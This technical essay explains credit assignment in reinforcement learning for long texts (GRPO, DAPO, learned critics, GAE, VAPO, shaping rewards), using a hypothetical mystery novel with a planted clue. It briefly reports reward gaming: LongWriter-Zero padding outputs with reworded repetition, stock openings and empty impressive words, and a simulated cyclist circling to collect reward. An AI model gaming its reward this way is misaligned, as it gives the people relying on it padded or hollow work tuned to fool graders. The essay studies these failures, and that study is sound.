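Say the book rated 8 has both the clue and the solution, the 7 has neither, the 6 has only the clue, and the 5 has only the solution, with the glove first appearing in chapter 29. The clue then receives +1.34 in one book and −0.45 in another, a net push toward including it. The solution receives +1.34 and −1.34. Those two credits follow different prefixes, so a model that takes chapter 2 into account can learn to use the glove only when the book has already introduced it. But a subplot about the vicar in the 7 also receives +0.45, and these four books don't show whether it improved the rating.

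The trainer usually takes several small updates from one batch, and GRPO borrows PPO's method of limiting them. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the book, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big).$$

At the first update, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Afterwards, with the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive credit stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. According to *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large training run by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, this limit hampers exploration because a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 per batch. *DAPO* raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 for probability increases. A model that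 seldom plants clues would have the same difficulty learning to plant more.

Some versions of the formula, including the one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), use a single probability ratio for the whole text. Applied literally to a novel, this would fail after the first update. If every token became 0.01% more likely, a 150,000-token book would become about 3.3 million times as likely, and clipping would remove the positive credit for the whole book.

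The mean in GRPO includes the book's own rating. Although a baseline mustn't depend on the choice being evaluated, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that including this rating is harmless, because it only makes the step slightly smaller. The novel rated 8 is 2 points above the other three books' average of 6. Its distance from the GRPO mean is 1.5, or three quarters as much, and the same fraction applies to all four books.

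Dividing by the standard deviation does change what training favours. Four novels rated 6.4, 6.5, 6.6 and 6.7 would receive exactly the credits in the table, although the best and worst are only 0.3 points apart and might swap places if the readers rated them again. Liu and colleagues point out that in mathematics this division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves out the division.

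If all four novels get the same rating, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from 600,000 tokens of fiction. *DAPO* handled the equivalent case in mathematics by discarding such groups and sampling more prompts until the batch was full. This raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. Doing the same with novels would waste a lot of compute. Averaging several readers' ratings would make exact ties rare, but dividing by the standard deviation would then magnify the small differences that remained.

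### Dividing by the length of the book

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each text before averaging over texts. Suppose two bad novels both have a credit of −1, one with 100,000 tokens and the other with 200,000. Each token of the shorter book contributes −1/100,000, and each token of the longer one −1/200,000, so padding a bad book to twice its length halves the penalty on each token. Among good books, the same division favours shorter ones.

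It's possible to write down what this version is really maximising. Ignore clipping and the standard deviation, and hold the baseline fixed. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y) - b}{|y|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y) - b}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The model is no longer learning to raise its expected rating. It is learning to raise the rating's distance from the baseline per token, and a novel rated below the baseline can improve on that measure just by getting longer.

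Two corrections appeared within a week of each other in March 2025. DAPO adds up the loss over all the tokens in a group and divides by their number, so each of those tokens counts equally. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, a longer text then has more total influence than a shorter one. This follows from the derivation, since a longer book contains more decisions. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. The constant is the cleaner choice, because DAPO's divisor varies between groups and gives each token less weight when a prompt produces long books.

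Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with the original GRPO on competition mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the original, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. In the DAPO experiments, token-level averaging raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, and its main benefit was steadier training.

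Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that with per-text averaging, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, which is consistent with the diluted penalty being the cause. But hard questions also produce long, wrong answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in discussing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a difference in length alone doesn't establish the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, where positive and negative credits roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related method that clips whole texts rather than tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both March 2025 corrections as partial and heuristic.

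Per-text averaging gives a token in a short novel more weight than a token in a long one. In Gurung and Lapata's collection, a token in the shortest book would get more than three times the weight of a token in the longest. If every mystery were 150,000 tokens long, dividing by length would only rescale the update.

### The price of one clue

Equal credit learns about the clue by comparing books that have it with books that don't, even though no one tells the trainer to look there. If $N$ books split evenly between the two, and ratings otherwise vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For an effect of size $\Delta$ to equal two standard errors,

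$$N = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

At $q = 0.1$ the clue is worth 0.3 points. With $\sigma = 1$, half the spread assumed in the earlier comparisons, this gives 178 books, or 27 million tokens, for one choice in one premise. The table shows how sensitive the figure is.

| Value of the clue | Standard deviation of ratings | Share of books with the clue | Books | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
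| 0.3 points | 1 | half | 178 | 27 million |
| 0.3 points | 1 | one in ten | 494 | 74 million |
| 0.3 points | 2 | half | 712 | 107 million |
| 1.5 points | 1 | half | 8 | 1.2 million |

Two standard errors is a modest requirement, because the measured gap would exceed that threshold only about half the time. Exceeding it four times out of five would take about 360 books. With only sixteen books, the measured gap would have the wrong sign 27% of the time.

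Training can change the model without first passing a significance test, but making many small, unreliable updates barely reduces the number of books needed to learn about a single isolated choice. The updates affecting the glove add up, but so does their noise, and their total is two standard errors from zero only after about the same 178 books.

A larger reduction in the number of books needed can come from using the same parameters to write every book. If the adjustment that makes the model keep track of a glove also makes it keep track of a torn letter or a stopped clock, then 178 books from 178 different premises can all contribute to one habit. Several set-ups in the same book may help even more. Suppose each novel contains ten set-ups worth 0.3 points each, and one change in the parameters affects all ten. If the effects add, the difference in rating is 3 points and the formula gives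 two books instead of 178. That is a best case, since readers may care less about the tenth clue than the first and the scale stops at 10.

There is some evidence of this kind of transfer in mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on easy school problems and nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. They interpret this as strengthening the model's existing reasoning habits rather than teaching it new knowledge. With a prompt format that suited the model badly, training on narrow sets of questions led to a lower plateau. By analogy, a model that has learned foreshadowing from thousands of published novels might need only a few ratings to use it more often. Sharing would help much less if the model had never learned foreshadowing.

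The figure of 27 million tokens is for learning about one clue when nothing learned from any other choice, in any book, carries over to it. Learning to write a better mystery could therefore take fewer. Sharing what is learned between choices can also do harm. If a few books with the vicar's subplot get high ratings by luck, the model may add vicars to every premise.

### Long writing with one credit per text

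In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) provide some of the strongest evidence that equal credit can train long writing. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model without instruction training, and gave it further next-word training on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO on writing requests from real users. Each output could be up to 14,000 tokens long, including a planning passage before the finished piece.

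Three reward models scored each output. The length model estimated a suitable range of word counts for the request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 for a 3,000-word essay. An output within the range scored 1, and a shorter one scored its length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,500-word essay would score 0.56. Outputs above the range also lost points. The writing model, built on Qwen2.5-72B, was trained on pairs of texts in which people had marked the better one, and it scored overall quality, including fluency and coherence. The format model checked that the output had one planning section and one answer, and it penalised repetition because a model can easily reach a target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

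The three scores have different scales, and simply adding them would let the one with the widest spread dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore normalised each score within the group of outputs for the same prompt and averaged the resulting advantages:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right).$$

Every token of an output, including the plan, received this one number. The averaging prevents length from outweighing quality, but like any method that divides by the group's spread, it can exaggerate small differences. If the outputs for a request are almost equally well written, small differences in the writing score still count as much as large differences in length.

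LongWriter-Zero did well for a 32-billion-parameter model. On WritingBench, where a critic model scores texts from 1 to 10, it averaged 8.69, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55 and practically tied with the much larger Qwen3-235B at 8.68. Its weakest area was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 against DeepSeek-R1's 8.6. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 requests that Wu and colleagues compiled themselves, it reached 1447 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players from the results of their games. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B both reached 1343. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which Wu and colleagues had also built the writing reward, so the judge and the reward may score the same kinds of writing highly. Three human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to both rivals overall, though they declared more ties than the automatic judge did.

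The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the recipe, show how much of the result came from elsewhere:

| Training | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book pretraining, planning and reinforcement learning | 8.69 | 1447 |
| Planning and reinforcement learning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.04 | 668 |

Imitating example texts reached an Elo of 964 from the original model, compared with 1221 for reinforcement learning. From the model with extra pretraining, the scores were 971 and 1447. The reinforcement learning approach also worked with a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 7.60 for the standard instruction-trained model of that size. However, Wu and colleagues didn't remove the rewards one at a time or compare equal credit with any finer method. Their experiments show that equal credit can produce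 large gains, but not whether another way of dividing the credit would produce more.

They also describe bad habits that the model picked up. It fell back on stock openings such as "Early morning...", inserted lightly reworded repetitions to fill space, and used impressive words that added nothing, because the reward models tended to favour them. Equal credit does not prevent this, because when texts with a stock opening score better, the opening gets the credit regardless of what the rest of the text contributed.

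The limit of 14,000 tokens covers the planning as well as the finished piece. It is less than a tenth of the mystery's length and would run out before the end of chapter 3. Only 40% of the test requests in Arena-Write called for more than 2,000 words, and the training requests included reports and business plans as well as stories. So LongWriter-Zero is evidence that one credit per text can improve writing of several thousand words, but it didn't test whether a model can learn to plant a detail and use it 130,000 tokens later.

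### The case for doing without a critic

The usual alternative to a group average is a learned critic. One practical reason to leave it out is that a critic is typically as large as the model it helps train and needs training of its own, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the saving at one of three full sets of model weights. This is substantial for 150,000-token texts, which already strain a computer's memory.

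They can also point to the experiments of Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which the critic compared continuations poorly. Shen and colleagues explain that when the update relies on a critic's predictions instead of the actual rating, the critic's errors can bias it, and more samples won't remove the bias. A group average avoids these errors because it makes no predictions about individual passages. With Dr. GRPO's corrections, its remaining error is mostly noise, which sampling more books reduces.

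However, each additional novel takes a lot of computation to write and needs its own rating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a text's credit depends entirely on comparison with the other texts sampled from the same prompt. The DAPO run sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts at every step. A batch of that many novels would contain 1.2 billion tokens and need 8,192 ratings. Writing it would take more than eleven hours, even at 30,000 tokens per second, the optimistic speed used earlier for branching.

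A group average also stays the same from the first page to the last. If a draft reaches chapter 29 without the clue, leaving the glove out of the solution is the sensible choice and gets a 6, but with a baseline of 6.25, training makes that choice slightly less likely. The foolish choice gets a 5 and is pushed down five times as hard, so over many books the model still comes to favor the sensible one. A baseline that took account of the missing clue would be 5.5 by then, and the sensible choice would get a credit of +0.5 the first time the model made it.

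## Learned value functions that predict the rating from an unfinished draft

A critic predicts the final rating from the draft so far, and its prediction serves as a baseline that changes as the book goes on. If the prediction rises when the muddy glove appears in chapter 2, the increase can serve as the glove's credit, 130,000 tokens before the model writes any solution.

### Training a critic

A critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, called the value head. This layer outputs a single number, the predicted rating, instead of a probability for each possible next token. The critic processes text from left to right, so one pass over a finished novel produces a prediction after every token, each based only on the text up to that point.

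The policy's own books are the training data. Once a novel has its rating $R$, the trainer pairs each of its prefixes with $R$ and adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2,$$

averaged over all the tokens. The exact value function minimises this error on average, but since two novels almost never share a first chapter, the critic has to learn from books that merely resemble each other. And although the mystery supplies 150,000 training pairs, they all have the same target, so together they contain only one rating's worth of information about what readers like.

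### Turning predictions into credit

The critic's predictions stand in for the exact values in the advantage, so each token's credit is the change in the prediction when it appears. After the last token, the actual rating takes over:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = R - V(s_T).$$

Researchers call $\delta_t$ the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the policy plants the clue in half its books and builds the solution on it with probability $q = 0.1$, whatever chapter 2 contains. A draft with the clue is then worth 6.2, a draft without it 5.9, and a draft that has not yet reached the choice 6.05. The table shows two critics' predictions for a book that has both passages. One critic predicts these values correctly, while the other's predictions don't take the glove into account until the solution mentions it.

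| Point in the draft | Accurate critic | Credit | Critic that misses the clue | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the clue | 6.05 | | 6.05 | |
| After the clue | 6.2 | +0.15 | 6.05 | 0 |
| After the solution | 8 | +1.8 | 8 | +1.95 |

The clue receives 0.15 here instead of 0.3 because half of the policy's books already have it. It would still receive 0.15 if chapter 29 ignored the glove, but the prediction would then drop from 6.2 to 6, and chapter 29 would receive the −0.2.

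The second critic assigns the same total credit of 1.95, but all of it goes to the solution. More books won't correct this, because the clue gets zero credit in every one as long as the critic's prediction doesn't change when the glove appears. Training therefore doesn't reinforce planting the clue.

The actual rating could replace the later predictions. The clue's credit is then +1.95 in the one book out of ten that uses it and −0.05 in the other nine. As with equal credit, the average is the correct 0.15, even if the critic's predictions don't change when a glove appears. But a single book's estimate is noisy, typically off by about a point if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point.

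A critic can easily score well on explained variance, the usual measure, and still miss the clue. Explained variance is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. Overlooking the glove puts each prediction off by 0.15, which adds 0.0225 to the average squared error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, that lowers explained variance by only about two percentage points. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly found that critics with high explained variance could be poor at comparing two continuations.

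A critic that starts with no information about mysteries would need about 178 books to separate a rating of 5.9 from one of 6.2, the same number that equal credit needs. It can need fewer only if it can use information about clues already in its language model, or if it can learn from books that an older policy wrote.

### Mixing predictions with the actual score

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) is a compromise between the two kinds of estimate. Looking $n$ tokens ahead before consulting the critic gives

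$$\hat{A}_t^{(n)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+n-1} = V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t),$$

and looking all the way to the end gives $R - V(s_t)$. GAE averages all of these. With a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the estimate that looks $n$ tokens ahead has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, and the one that reaches the end takes whatever weight is left. The difference $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. So the average simplifies to

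$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the credit is the next prediction minus the current one. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the credit is the actual rating minus the current prediction.

The rating appears only in $\delta_T$, so its direct weight for a token $d$ steps from the end is $\lambda^d$. With PPO's usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight at a distance of 1,000 tokens, about a fifth of a chapter, is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. At the distance between the clue and the solution, the weight has nearly 2,900 zeros after the decimal point, and a computer rounds it to zero.

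This doesn't matter if the critic is accurate. Its prediction rises by 0.15 as the glove appears in the text, so that passage gets its credit directly, without any having to be passed back from chapter 30. The later differences average to zero because an accurate prediction already accounts for everything that might follow, so every value of $\lambda$ gives the right credit on average. If the critic misses the clue, though, its predictions jump only in chapter 29, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ almost none of that jump reaches chapter 2.

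Errors in a critic's predictions bias a token's credit only if the predictions are made after the token, because those are used in place of the final rating. The prediction made before the token is only a baseline.

The full formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the value of the next state in each $\delta_t$ and replaces $\lambda^l$ with $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Both settings shrink later terms in the sum, but $\lambda$ affects only the estimate of the advantage, while $\gamma$ also changes which novels training favors. With $\gamma = 0.99999$ per token, an 8 at the end of 150,000 tokens has a discounted value of about 1.8 at the start, and a 6 at the end of 100,000 tokens has one of about 2.2. Training would therefore favor the shorter, worse novel, which is another reason $\gamma$ is usually set to 1.

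### Why ordinary PPO failed on long mathematics answers

Yuan and colleagues encountered both a biased critic and a vanishing reward when they used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, accuracy fell and the answers became much shorter. The automatic check that scored the answers was unlikely to favour short ones, so they examined the advantages and found that these were systematically more positive for tokens near the beginning of an answer.

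Yuan and colleagues traced the bias to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which trainers do because both models turn a text into a number. But a reward model learns only from complete texts and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. A reward model for mysteries might mark down a draft that stops at chapter 15 because nobody has caught the murderer yet, whereas a critic should predict the finished book's rating, perhaps a 6. When the critic starts as a reward model, its prediction rises as the text gets longer, and GAE adds up the increases, which favors early tokens. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this preference made the answers shorter.

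The paper's remedy for this bias is to pretrain the critic before training the policy. The policy stays fixed and generates answers, and the critic trains on their final scores until its error and explained variance settle. The error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper interprets the fast phase as the critic learning the range of the scores, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens helped. Continuing into the slow phase raised accuracy. At the same point in later training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps and 30.1% with 100. With 150 steps it was 25.1%, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit.

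The vanishing reward also affects the critic's training. If the critic's targets come from GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$, its predictions at early tokens are trained almost entirely on its other predictions rather than on the score. Yuan and colleagues therefore set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, so that its prediction at every prefix is trained directly on the final score, and keep a lower $\lambda$ for the policy to reduce noise. They call the combination of these settings and value pretraining VC-PPO.

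They also argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias. This is true of the prediction used as a baseline, but read literally, the claim is too strong for $\lambda$ below 1, because later predictions then replace part of the score. For example, at $\lambda = 0$ the critic that missed the clue gives it a credit of 0, when the correct credit is 0.15.

VC-PPO's headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 on the AIME mathematics competition, but the two figures seem to come from different set-ups. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 and VC-PPO scored 41.9. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9. VC-PPO outperformed GRPO only on mathematics, which made up most of the training data. The two methods scored about the same on science questions and programming problems.

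The tests of the policy's $\lambda$ give the most direct comparison between relying on predictions and relying on actual scores. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the policy scored 34.3 at $\lambda = 0.9$, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Even with answers of at most 8,000 tokens, relying entirely on the actual score ($\lambda = 1$) gave a result about 12 points lower than $\lambda = 0.99$, presumably because the actual score is noisy.

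### A λ that depends on the length of the text

A fixed $\lambda$ looks the same number of tokens ahead in a 100-token answer and in a novel. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make the setting depend on length. For a long text, the weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of tokens that GAE takes into account. They set this equal to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the text's length $l$, which gives

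$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The method uses $\alpha = 0.05$ for the policy and keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic. It also includes value pretraining and several changes unrelated to the critic. The table lists AIME scores from the two groups of experiments. The columns come from different training set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Training | Yuan and colleagues, 8,000-token limit | Yue and colleagues |
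| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | not applicable | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

The critic doesn't account for all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, it scored 54. The ablations do show that VAPO's score depends heavily on training the critic well. When Yue and colleagues skipped pretraining the critic, VAPO scored lower than DAPO, which has no critic.

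For the mystery, $\alpha = 0.05$ gives $\lambda = 1 - 1/7{,}500$, or about 0.99987. This is high enough for credit to pass easily between adjacent chapters, but not between chapters 2 and 29. At any book length, the weight of the final rating for the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is two billionths when $\alpha = 0.05$. Two 2026 projects with longer texts raised $\alpha$ to 1.5, which increases this weight to about a half. The last column below gives the average credit that reaches the clue if the critic misses it, compared with the correct figure of 0.15.

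| Policy's setting | λ for the mystery | Weight 5,000 tokens ahead | Weight 130,000 tokens ahead | Credit for a clue the critic misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.95 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹² | about 10⁻²⁸⁹⁶ | 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.99987 | 0.51 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 1.5 | 0.9999956 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Actual score only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

Further down the table, the clue depends less on the critic and more on luck in the chapters in between. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the method is already closer to using the actual rating than to using predictions. The critic would still help somewhat as a baseline, but much of the expected noise reduction would be lost.

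### Critics for longer texts

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics on agent runs of up to 128,000 tokens, close to the length of the mystery. The agents solved mathematics problems with the help of a Python program or repaired software over as many as 300 turns. Each prompt got only one run, so the critic had to supply the baseline that would otherwise come from averaging a group of runs. With the same clipping rule for both methods, training with a critic outscored GRPO by 97.3 to 93.5 on AIME 2025, 74.8 to 70.8 on the harder BeyondAIME, and 29.8 to 27.0 on a set of software repairs. Critics can therefore work somewhere near novel length. But the average run was shorter than the 128,000-token limit, and the runs included messages from tools that could reveal whether a plan was working.

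When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's recent scores, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell to 55.3. The original VAPO recipe collapsed after about 90 steps in their set-up, where the policy could change several times before a long run finished.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, worked on answers of up to 62,000 tokens and identified a problem that would be worse for novels. Among answers of more than 24,000 tokens, the starting policy got only 5.0% right, while a later version got 61.8% right. A critic pretrained only on the starting policy's answers is therefore trained on very few good long answers, and may learn to associate length with failure. They instead pretrained the critic on answers from policies of different strengths. This gave more accurate predictions early on and better final results, although the mixed dataset also differed in size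 from the single-policy one.

They also found that in a 35-billion-parameter model, the newly added value head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the gradient during the first ten updates. As a result, the usual limit on the size of an update also shrank the changes to the rest of the critic. Starting the value head with weights very close to zero reduced the early error from 0.72 to 0.45.

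With these repairs, the critic raised the average score over seven benchmarks to 80.5, from 76.4 with an improved version of GRPO. On a 397-billion-parameter model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 85.1 to 87.3. Each training step took 27–40% longer. All the tasks had checkable answers, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues didn't systematically repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied.

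*Li2SAO* (2026) is less encouraging about texts written in one go. It also found that an uncalibrated critic slows early training, so it uses group comparisons until the critic is accurate enough to take over. The calibrated critic then assigned credit across long interactions with tools, but on reasoning without tools it added little to a single baseline for the whole answer. This doesn't quite contradict S3AC, which did show gains on such reasoning, but it makes the size of the benefit uncertain. A novel is closer to the case without tools, because the main new information in a mystery comes from the plot, and a critic can only detect it by interpreting the text well.

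### What a critic for novels would have to read

The compute needed to read a draft is the least of the difficulties with a critic. One pass over the mystery gives all 150,000 predictions, whereas branching at every chapter requires generating 18.6 million tokens of new text. Training the critic takes additional compute, and holding a second large model takes additional memory. *SAPO* (2026) reduces both by using one model as policy and critic, and it matched standard PPO on agent tasks.

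*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in words before it states a value, because a single pass may not be expressive enough to compute an accurate one. The reasoning could include the fact that the glove is still unexplained and an estimate of how likely the writer is to return to it. Doing this after every token would take far too much computation, but doing it at the end of each chapter takes only 30 predictions. Even if the critic reread the book from the beginning each time, it would read 2.3 million tokens, or about 15.5 novels, and saving its earlier calculations would avoid most of that.

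If the critic predicts the rating only at chapter ends, all 5,000 tokens of chapter 2 get the same credit, which is the prediction after the chapter minus the prediction before it. If the predictions are accurate, this credit is still right on average for each token, because the earlier prediction is a baseline that doesn't change within the chapter. The glove's credit still depends on luck in the rest of its chapter, but not in the next 28 chapters. Applying $\lambda$ once per chapter also reduces the effect of distance. Chapter 29 is 27 steps from chapter 2, and $0.95^{27}$ is 0.25, so even a clue that the critic missed would get a quarter of the credit it deserved.

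The available evidence favours finer predictions. Hou and colleagues tried giving each agent turn one value and one credit. After 400 training steps, accuracy on BeyondAIME was 62.8 with a prediction at the end of each turn and 66.8 with a prediction at every token. They attribute the difference to the finer training signal that token-level values give both the critic and the policy. A trainer could keep that signal by training the critic on every token but using its predictions only at chapter ends. Hou and colleagues tested a similar variant, which averaged the token predictions within each turn, and its accuracy was slightly lower still, at 60.5. However, an agent's turns are a poor model of chapters, and a critic that reasons in words can't predict at every token.

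*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also assigns credit from changes in value between larger units, here a search agent's tool calls. Instead of training a critic, it uses a frozen language model to measure how probable the known correct answer is given everything the agent has found. A tool call earns credit if it makes that answer more probable. A search may only produce a list of links, with the useful information appearing when the agent opens one, so each call also gets a share of the progress made in the next two. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method scored 35.6 on a search benchmark, compared with 30.0 for GRPO alone, which gives no credit for value changes. It scored 28.9 when it looked too many calls ahead, though these were single training runs. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not suit long or open-ended outputs, and a mystery has no correct text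 whose probability the frozen model could measure.

If the novel is longer than the critic's context window, the critic has to read a summary in place of the earlier chapters. If the mystery's summary leaves out the glove, the critic can't detect whether the draft includes it. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains coding agents that periodically replace their history with a summary, and it extends GAE across the resulting segments, which the paper describes as an approximation to credit for the full run.

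### Predicting an ending that doesn't exist

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen, calibrated critic scored unfinished mathematics answers about as accurately as complete ones, with a limit of 5,120 tokens. If that worked for novels, a trainer could stop a book at chapter 20 and use the predicted rating, but much of a mystery's rating depends on its last chapters. At the end of chapter 28, a book with the clue has a 10% chance of an 8 and a 90% chance of a 6. Even a perfect critic can only predict the average, 6.2, and the choice in chapter 29 alone gives the actual rating a standard deviation of 0.6 points around that prediction.

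The critic's predictions therefore have to account for the writer's habits as well as the readers' tastes. This makes published fiction misleading as training data. A published author who draws attention to a muddy glove will usually come back to it, so a critic trained on published mysteries would predict ratings as if $q$ were high, and would overvalue the clue in a draft by a model that uses only one clue in ten. Pooling books from weak and strong models, as in S3AC, causes a milder version of the same problem, which later training on the current policy's books has to correct.

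Zhang classes critics as predictive proxies unless someone has calibrated them against real continuations or interventions. Calibration is practical for chapter 29 because each continuation is only two chapters long, but for chapter 2 it would again take about 178 finished books. A preliminary test that needs less computation is to give the critic the same chapter 2 with and without the glove. If the predictions are the same, the critic has missed the clue, but if they differ, the trainer still doesn't know whether the difference is the right size.

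### Keeping up with the writer

A critic goes out of date as the policy improves. Suppose the policy learns to use clues during training, raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9. A draft with the clue is now worth 7.8 and one without it 5.1, so planting the clue has an advantage of 1.35. A critic that still reflects the old policy predicts 6.05 before the clue and 6.2 after it, so it gives planting the clue an advantage of only 0.15, a ninth of the correct amount.

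The standard response is to train the critic faster than the policy. Hou and colleagues gave the critic a learning rate five times as high as the policy's and updated it twice for each policy update. Cutting this to one update lowered accuracy on BeyondAIME from 74.8 to 69.8. Faster training still needs fresh ratings, which are much easier to get in mathematics. Some of the S3AC runs used 4,096 answers in each batch. The same number of mysteries would contain 614 million tokens, and someone would have to rate them all before the critic could catch up with the policy. Pretraining the critic also requires many ratings. VAPO warmed up its critic for 50 steps, and even if each step used only one mini-batch of 512 texts, doing the same for novels would take 25,600 rated books.

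Hou and colleagues also ran one test on writing. A judge model rewarded good responses in a preferred style, which changed twice during training, from cute to a melodramatic style known in Japanese as *chuunibyou* and then to classical. The policy recovered faster after each change with a critic than with a baseline averaged over the last 128 rewards. So a critic can adapt to a changing target in writing as well as in mathematics. Style was a favourable case, however, because it shows in the first few sentences and the judge assesses it in every text. A change in $q$ shows only in chapter 29, and it improves the ending only in books that planted the clue.

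## Extra rewards along the way and how they can change the goal

A group average and a critic both learn from ratings of finished books, and each may need hundreds of them before the muddy glove in chapter 2 gets reliable credit. A trainer who already believes that good mysteries plant clues could reward the clue directly, as soon as the model writes it. An extra reward of this kind is a shaping reward. If $F_t$ is the shaping reward at step $t$, training maximises

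$$J'(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\right]$$

instead of $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]$. The model now gets feedback in every chapter, but the novel with the highest total may no longer be the one with the highest rating.

### A bonus for cliffhangers

Suppose a trainer notices that readers enjoy cliffhangers and adds 0.1 points for each chapter that ends on one. One novel ends all 30 chapters on a cliffhanger, even the last, and readers rate it 6. Another has five well-placed cliffhangers, and readers rate it 8. With the bonus, the first novel totals 9.0 and the second 8.5, so training favours the novel that readers rated lower.

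The first book has 25 more cliffhangers and a rating 2 points lower, so it has the higher total whenever the bonus per cliffhanger is above 2/25 = 0.08 points. More generally, if a book's total bonus is always between 0 and $B$ points, the book with the highest total is rated at most $B$ points below the highest-rated book. Here $B$ is 3, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 10.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. A language model can't return to an earlier prefix, because the text only gets longer, but it can repeat whatever earns the extra reward in chapter after chapter.

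### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

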